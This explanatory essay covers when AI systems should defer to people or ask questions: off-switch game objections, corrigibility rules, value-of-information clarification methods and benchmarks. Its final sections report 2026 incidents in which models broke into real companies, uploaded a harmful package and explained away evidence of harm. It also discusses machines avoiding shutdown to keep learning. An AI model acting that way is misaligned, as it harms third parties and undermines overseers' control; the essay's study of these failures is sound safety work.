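One of Neth's two objections is that the machine may not value learning. If it is risk-averse, has imprecise credences, or doubts that it will conditionalize, it can have reason to refuse free information, including Alice's answer.

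The other objection applies even to a machine that meets all of Good's conditions. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose that in the second case her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. There is a 90% chance that she would like it, by 45 on average, and Rob then books it with probability 1 − ε. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it, by 5 on average, and Rob then books it by mistake with probability ε. Asking is therefore worth

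0.9(1 − ε)(45) + 0.1ε(−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so asking is worse if ε is more than 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The limit is this low because a mistaken "no" loses Alice 45 on average, while a mistaken "yes" loses her only 5. The same calculation for other ranges shows how quickly the limit falls as Rob becomes more confident.

| Range of utility to Alice | Value of booking | Value of asking if she is never wrong | Error rate above which Rob should not ask |
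|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring is different from learning. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth only 39.7 in the second case. If Alice says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it has an expected utility of about 2.8. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose for itself, it would book the hotel whatever she said, just as Jill would prescribe drug A whatever the 95% test showed. Listening would do no harm, but people can't stop a machine that goes ahead whatever they say.

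Defenders of the approach can reply that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences can do better for her than one that obeys every order. However, a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about will obey her less than it should.

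People's mistakes may also do less damage than Neth's example suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice answers at random when the hotel's utility to her is between −5 and 5, and correctly otherwise. She is then wrong 5% of the time, four times Neth's limit, but her mistakes reduce the value of asking only from 40.5 to about 40.4, so Rob should still ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that in some versions of the game the person has no incentive to lie, though people could still deceive themselves or be misheard through a bad microphone.

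These replies don't answer Neth's more general point. If answers are wrong at some fixed rate, however low, a sufficiently confident machine will stop asking, and whether its confidence is reasonable depends on the credences it started with. The off-switch game was meant to save designers from having to specify people's wishes correctly, but they now have to specify the machine's initial credences correctly, which may be just as hard. Neth imagines a machine that is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Usually asking about hotels would do little to make up for carrying out that plan without asking.

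### When the machine has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the act. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), study what happens when she doesn't. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant writes the code. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

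| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, but can't say which kind of code it has written. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant shouldn't always defer, even though the user is rational, asking is free and the assistant wants only what she wants.

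One remedy is to let the assistant tell her what it knows. If it can say which kind of code it has written, she can make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the payoff. But if it can pass on only part, letting it say more can make it defer less often in optimal play.

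Giving the user more information can also make the best assistant ask less often. In another version of the game, a user who knows only the first digit of her version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she learns the full number, the pair can run the code in more cases without a crash, which raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3. To achieve that payoff, the assistant must run one of its two kinds of code without asking.

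Garber and colleagues see reason to worry when the assistant doesn't ask, even though the user gains in these examples, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. If the payoffs leave out the value of her private photographs, for instance, the strategy with the highest payoff could be bad for her.

A machine may also fail to warn people of a danger because it expects them to approve its action anyway. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and that the stack will probably topple. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values the job at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Its expected value to her is therefore 49, so she would approve it. In Tong's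 model, the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot expects her to say yes, it goes ahead without asking.

The robot and the operator both want to avoid the accident. If they had agreed beforehand that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, she would have known from the question to stop the job. Tong calculates that such an agreement would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, even though the robot is unsure how much the operator minds accidents.

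### Learning without asking

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A machine that expects to learn people's wishes by watching them may calculate that it does best to avoid being switched off until it has learned all it can. After that, it has no further reason to defer.

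This would be harmless if the machine reached the right conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the color. Once people tell it that they like red, it has nothing more to ask them.

Russell replied that an AI could be this wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. An AI that hadn't ruled those wishes out from the start would ask permission and act cautiously as long as it had more to learn. He added that continuing to observe people who are trying to switch it off is an act, so the AI should propose doing that first unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. If the AI's idea of people's wishes was only slightly wrong, they might still get 99.9% of what they could have had.

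Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of this approach, answered that a machine will stop asking once more information isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, as Jill does with her blood tests. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also thinks that any starting point people now know how to write down would lead the machine to conclusions far from what they want. Russell is right that the paperclip example is extreme, but his reply makes deference depend on the machine's initial credences, which is also Neth's complaint.

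### A calculation or a rule

If designers can't be sure that those credences are right, they could make deference a rule that holds even when the machine calculates that acting alone is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a machine should accept correction even if its code contains errors. Its obedience to a shutdown command should therefore depend on something easier to check than all its credences and goals, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

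Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a machine with five goals, in order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such a machine would wait for approval even in situations like those Garber and colleagues describe. Benavoli and colleagues similarly want instructions to shut down to have lexical priority over everything else the machine does.

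Giving lexical priority to the rule against killing the innocent caused trouble because people are rarely certain whether an act would break it. A rule that requires a machine to ask for approval is easier to follow, since the machine can usually check whether it has asked. Designers still have to decide which acts require approval, because an assistant that asked before every small step would be useless.

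In the hotel example, a rule that makes Rob ask before booking protects Alice if Rob is overconfident, but leaves her slightly worse off if Rob is right. Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time, and Rob believes the range is −10 to 90. If Rob is right, the rule loses her about 0.3 on average. If the range is really −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth about 17.5, so the rule gains her about 7.5. The rule is therefore better if the designers think there is more than about a 4% chance that Rob is overconfident in this way. Rob can't discover its overconfidence by repeating the calculation with the same credences.

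Allowing exceptions can be better than a strict rule, but only if the machine can identify them reliably. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers an AI that receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, 900 of which are ill-founded. It scores 1 for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and −1 for each ill-founded one, so it gets −800 if it keeps them all and 0 if it drops them all. If it also has a signal that picks out 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions and only 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones, it can keep just those 140 and score 50. The same signal wouldn't be good enough if mistakes were more serious. If each ill-founded conclusion scored −20 instead of −1, keeping the 140 would score 95 − 900 = −805, and the AI should drop all 1,000.

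The same reasoning applies to a machine that might override people's objections or act without asking. It can reasonably use its own judgment about a hotel booking that Alice can cancel. When an act could do severe or permanent harm, a strict rule is safer, because the machine would need extremely reliable grounds for an exception, and people are unsure how reliable the machine is.

A rule to ask doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a machine can always defer and still do more harm than good. The five goals benefit people overall only if someone switches the machine off whenever she has reason to expect harm. The warehouse operator would have approved the job if the robot had asked without explaining why, so the rule should also require the robot to tell her about the bracket.

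## Whether an AI can judge when a question is worth asking

An assistant that can't ask about everything has to judge which questions are worth a person's time. Older programs such as Pathfinder could calculate a question's value only if experts supplied the probabilities. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this requirement kept such programs from spreading widely. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now supply rough probabilities themselves, and researchers have used them to build agents that value a question much as Jill values a blood test.

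### Putting a price on a question

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to book her a flight to London. It finds a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, and estimates a 60% chance that she cares more about the price.

| | She wants the cheap flight (60%) | She wants the fast flight (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the cheap flight | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Book the fast flight | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
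| Ask, then book | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Her answer is worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. If answering is a nuisance equal to a loss of 0.5, the agent should ask.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure that a language model can follow for any request:

1. List what the user might want and give each possibility a probability.
2. Find the act with the highest expected utility.
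3. Write several questions that might help.
4. For each question, estimate how likely each answer is and how it would change the probabilities.
5. Find the best act after each answer and average the expected utilities.
6. Subtract the expected utility of acting now and the cost of the question.
7. If the best question has a positive result, ask it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, act.

Dong and colleagues use only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, to keep the list of possible answers short. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that also handles open questions. In one version, the model makes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then writes five questions and, for each guess, one possible answer to every question.

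### Why being unsure isn't enough

A simpler agent might keep asking until it is 90% confident. It has no idea whether the woman prefers a window or an aisle seat, so it asks. If the wrong seat would lose her only 0.2, the answer is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, less than the nuisance of giving it. But if it is 95% sure that she means London in England, not Ontario, it books without asking. If a ticket to the wrong country would lose her 40, asking would be worth 0.05 × 40 = 2.

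Another approach is to ask the question whose answer would reduce uncertainty most. By the usual measure, entropy, the answer to the seat question gives 1 bit of information because both answers are equally likely, and the answer to the 60–40 question about price gives 0.97 bits. An agent that followed this rule would ask about the seat first. If only middle seats were left, her answer would change nothing, but both rules could still have the agent ask about the seat.

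A confidence threshold is reasonable if every mistake is equally bad. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves that, in that case, an agent should ask whenever its chance of error is greater than the harm of asking, as a fraction of the harm of a mistake, plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If asking does a twentieth as much harm as a mistake and 2% of answers are wrong, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 7%. But in most real tasks, some mistakes are much worse than others.

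Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. An agent had to identify one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, pick the flight a user would prefer, or shop for a product from an incomplete description. They compared the method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they knew enough, or used a confidence threshold. The method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison favored the rivals, because the researchers tried several settings for them and used whichever turned out best.

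A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal earned 1, and each question subtracted 0.05 in both tasks. In one animal game, one agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. A second agent, which had a 90% confidence threshold, needed 17 questions. In a medical case, the second agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the first asked 13 and got it right.

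The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In the combined animal and medical game, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, and the best rival scored 3.65. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 and a rival scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, so the method must have overvalued some of its questions.

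### When the user can correct a mistake

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, but this version saw examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

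The choice of questions can't explain the whole improvement. With the examples, REVOIR beat the agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points, so it probably also made better use of the answers. The penalty for each question was equivalent to only 0.05 percentage points of preferences satisfied, so REVOIR must have stopped asking mainly because it no longer predicted that the answers would improve the meal.

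REVOIR also takes into account that a user may correct the agent after it acts. Suppose the woman can change her flight for free, but the nuisance of telling the agent to do so counts as a loss of 1. If the agent books the cheap flight at once, there is a 60% chance that she is happy with it and a 40% chance that she corrects it, for an average of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 9) = 9.6. Asking first gives 9.5, so the agent should book without asking. If the ticket can't be changed, booking at once is worth only 6.8, so the agent should ask first.

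In a test with ambiguous factual questions, one version of REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct its answers, it asked 2.4 questions, received 1.2 corrections and ended with slightly better answers. With the same change, an agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from 3.9 questions to 11.9 questions and corrections combined. A variant of REVOIR that tried to learn as much as possible also asked too many questions. With the largest word budget and no corrections, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.54 out of 1 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.55.

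More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at judging when to ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers without considering whether the user could help. This may be because training rewarded the models for answering.

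Sometimes a model can avoid the choice by covering every interpretation. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize length, though, and a user in a hurry might prefer one short question to a long list. A user can still read a list quickly, but an agent booking the woman's flight can't book five and let her pick one.

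### When to ask, and whose question comes first

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from agents' instructions and supplied them at set points during the work. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. The rate was 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, but only 44% if they learned it halfway through. Supplying missing data stayed useful for longer, because agents could often find some of it themselves. But agents that received the data 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never received it. The samples were small, but agents may spoil finished work when they try to fit in late information.

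In the same study, three models worked on incomplete tasks and could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through, on average, which is too late if the missing information is the task's goal. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date.

An agent can also look for the answer in old records, or get on with other work while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this choice for agents that share one busy person. In one of their examples, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. Notifying her costs 1, her answer costs another 1, and so does each period in which the task is unfinished. An agent that asks first can still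 search while she is busy, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The total expected costs are as follows:

| First step | No other work to do | One period of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search the records | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask the person | 3.30 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with other work should ask at once and do that work while she answers. The chance that she has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of her time.

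When several agents share one person, whether a question is worth asking also depends on the other agents' questions. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, but its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If she also has a task C that only she can settle, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C. Scoring each task separately can't always give the right order, so a fixed penalty per question is only an approximation.

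Wang and colleagues propose counting the delay a question causes to other tasks as part of the cost of asking it. In 864 simulated cases, this kept costs within 0.07% of the minimum on average, and 18–31% below those of three simple rules for when to ask. They also tested language-model agents on purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method reduced costs by 11% on average compared with ignoring the other tasks. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the reduction varied widely between them.

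### Unclear software jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 100 software jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The initial request for each job left out important requirements. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to write the software without further help. A job counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

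GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, succeeded on 6% of the jobs without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking was clearly worthwhile, but it produced only half to two thirds of the improvement that came from having all the requirements at the start. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 67% after asking.

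Some of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding. When the researchers questioned agents about hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got 3–6% of them wrong, depending on the model. Agents are told to clarify important details and lose no marks for asking questions, however many they ask, so the benchmark mainly tests whether they ask the right ones.

### Medical tests with prices

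Microsoft's 2025 benchmark charges for information. Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. An agent starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A visit costs $300, and each test has a price from a large US health system.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
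|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. Without these instructions, the model o3 "seemed to lack a theory of information value", ordering tests that were reasonable but not the most informative for the money. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked him about hand sanitizer, confirmed it with a test and spent $795.

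The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were generalists who could not look anything up or consult a colleague. The benchmark reports accuracy and cost separately, so it doesn't establish when an agent should stop investigating. The most accurate setting costs $4,788 more per case than the cheaper one and gets 5.6 more cases in 100 right, which is about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying to find a treatable cancer but not to identify a disease with no treatment.

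The benchmark couldn't show whether agents order too many tests for ordinary patients, because none of its 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, many with harmless causes. Agents see the price of each test and receive the patient's real result. If the hospital never did the test, the agent still pays for it but gets no result.

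Wu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 400 of these visits. The best model was right about half the time, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of conditions that needed urgent treatment, such as heart attacks. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and the lowest median cost, $105, but it missed 42 of the 139 urgent cases, while Qwen3.6-35B missed 34 at a median cost of $374. The difference of eight patients could be chance, but a hospital that looked only at average score and cost would not see it.

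Newer systems plan their spending from the start. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) describes an agent that buys tests one at a time to distinguish normal aging, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The agent scores 77.7% on a measure that counts the three groups equally, at an average cost of $50 per patient. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) limits its agent to a fixed set of evidence types, partly because clinicians find it harder to audit an agent that can request anything.

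### What the calculations leave out

In most tests of when to ask, a language model or a script plays the user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instructs one such user to reply in under 20 words and reveal only the detail requested, whereas real people ramble, lose patience and change their minds. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked human volunteers to judge whether the final answers in some of REVOIR's conversations and those of a rival were satisfactory. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases overall, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the answer. REVOIR also continued to perform well when a fifth of the simulated replies were useless, such as "Just go with your best guess." These results are encouraging, but none of the tests involved people who were actually trying to get a meal or a flight.

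The designers also set the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues award 10 points for a correct diagnosis and deduct 0.05 for each question, which assumes that a correct diagnosis is worth 200 questions. A patient in pain might weigh them differently. *GraphDx* (2026) has a language model estimate the price of each medical test. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for discomfort, delay and risk, but even accurate prices don't fully capture these, since a cheap biopsy can hurt more than an expensive scan.

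The calculation of whether to ask usually leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a man tells his agent to delete a shared folder. The agent is certain what he wants, so it calculates that asking has no value. If his colleagues still need the files, the agent should ask them or at least warn him, but it will do so only if its utilities include their losses. Wang and colleagues count the delay that one question causes to other tasks, but all those tasks belong to the same person.

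REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues each evaluate one question at a time. An agent that reasons this way can stop asking too soon when two questions are useful only together, as Jill's two 95% accurate tests are.

The probabilities come from the model's own reports. Dong and colleagues found these reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter more. An overconfident agent underestimates the value of asking questions. If it had left Ontario off its list of possibilities, it would assign no value to asking which London the woman meant.

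## Whether AI agents check, and heed what they find

A person booking a flight can correct an agent that asks too few questions, but an agent working alone for 30 hours has to notice for itself when it should check something, and then act on what it finds. During security tests in 2026, several Anthropic models either failed to check or didn't act on what they found, and broke into the systems of real companies. Anthropic published a long analysis of the models' reasoning that September.

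### Training a model not to ask

Developers want an agent to stop before it does harm, but they don't want it to keep bothering people. In its first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said it most wanted to see a model recognize that its target was real and stop without being prompted. Anthropic's training of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had partly worked against this.

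Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practiced on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned a reward on those tasks only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, so it trained the second version without them and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

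Anthropic now thinks leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave the copy more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy scored 2.8 on average and the released model 4.1. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty for questions also did damage.

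Such a penalty is reasonable if the trainers can tell which questions are unnecessary. But if a question is a nuisance equal to a loss of 0.5, and the disaster it might prevent is a loss of 1,000, the agent should ask even if only one question in 1,999 prevents a disaster. Employees who try the model for a few weeks will notice the nuisance but probably never see a disaster, much as OpenAI's A/B test showed that users enjoyed flattery but didn't reveal the harm.

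### Real systems in a simulated exercise

The break-ins happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and didn't say which systems were off limits. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic found three incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and a fourth in August. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

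To find out what had influenced the models, the researchers used a method called resampling:

1. Cut off the record of a run just before an important decision.
2. Edit the evidence in it, for example by adding a sign that a system is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times.
4. Compare how often it takes the harmful step with and without the edit.

If an edit changes the rate, the model was responding to that evidence. The method has two weaknesses. Another AI model has to invent the computer's responses when a replay lasts several steps, and the record already contains harmful acts that may encourage more of them.

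### The question Opus 4.7 didn't ask

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the run, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its website was reachable from the model's workstation. It then downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

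The model raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers interrupted to ask if it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

The model's other answers gave it a strong reason to check. When asked what the system was, it put the chance that it belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise at 25% on average. Suppose the flag is worth 10 units, and breaking into an unrelated company does 1,000 units of harm and yields no flag. Going ahead is worth (0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 1000) = −242.5, stopping is worth 0, and asking the organizers first is worth 7.5 minus the inconvenience of asking. If nobody was available to answer, the model should have stopped. Going ahead would be better than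 stopping only if a break-in did less than 30 units of harm, three times the value of the flag.

Opus 4.7 would probably have respected the answer. In the replays, it took some action against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference, since the model had already identified the business as real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

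### A long investigation with the wrong answer

An unreleased research model reached the internet while looking for its intended target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then used about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to investigate whether this internet was real. After running tests, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and it attacked systems that it took to be other competitors' targets.

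Some of the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. Even so, the model's reading was lopsided. It described 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. When researchers showed a separate copy of the same model each item without the rest of the record, it described 66% of the items that way. The original model's wrong conclusion recurred in 75% of replays.

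Near the end of the run, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. In its July account, Anthropic gave the model credit for this and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If it tended to make the same decision every time, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

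The model gave up more readily when it had an easy way to do so. In one set of replays, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if something in the setup had failed, and it always quit within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's system.

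### Evidence that made no difference

Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had written earlier that if it was on the real internet, uploading the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and never seriously reconsidered.

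Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of what the model saw during the run came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified the systems as real after only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether the systems were real. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

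The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it uploaded the package. The model had become more confident that it was doing no harm as evidence to the contrary accumulated.

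In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. With the figures used for Opus 4.7, going ahead at 5% has an expected value of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 1000) = −40.5, and is worthwhile only below about 1%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, the model called its 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. It also said that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself. Across all cases where it admitted some chance of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

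Stronger evidence affected the model's statements more than its actions. When it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took the next step towards the attack about 45% of the time either way. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from trying to upload the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

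A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but 40% of the time when the model took three more turns after it. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also affect how it reads new evidence.

### How more evidence can make an agent more wrong

Good's theorem doesn't cover someone who interprets the evidence to favor one answer. For her, a longer investigation can be worse than a short one.

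Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether its surroundings are real or simulated, and they are in fact real. It runs ten tests that are each right 80% of the time, so about eight point to "real". But the agent misreads half of those eight as pointing to "simulated", so it counts four results for "real" and six for "simulated". It still treats each result as 80% reliable, so each one multiplies the odds by four in its direction. The two extra results for "simulated" give odds of 16 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, and twenty tests misread at the same rate would give odds of 256 to 1.

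A fair reader who started at even odds would, after the first ten tests, have odds of 4,096 to 1 that the surroundings were real. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards "simulated" partly because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Such a starting assumption can be reasonable, but it should give way to evidence. Even an agent that began 99.9% sure it was in a simulation should conclude from these ten tests that the real internet was about four times as likely.

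The agent could also work out the truth from its own biased notes if it allowed for the bias. It records "real" 40% of the time when its surroundings are real and 10% when they aren't, so a "real" note still favors real surroundings by 4 to 1. It records "simulated" 60% of the time when its surroundings are real and 90% when they aren't, so a "simulated" note favors simulated surroundings by only 3 to 2. Four "real" notes and six "simulated" ones therefore give odds of about 22 to 1 that the surroundings are real.

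Admitting a bias is not enough unless the conclusion also changes. When researchers told the research model that it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, it admitted at least some bias every time but changed its mind about the internet in 28% of its answers.

### What a model's own account is worth

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from the model's own statements. It blamed the mistake on its wish to publish quickly.

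A model's account of itself depends on how people ask for it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained some sign that the systems were real. These tools can produce false details, so Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. A model's explanation after the event is no more reliable, since it may only be a plausible story that fits the record.

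A second investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), compared the answers of a model, Mythos 5, with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had run its own security exercises with internet access deliberately turned on. The assessment found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project.

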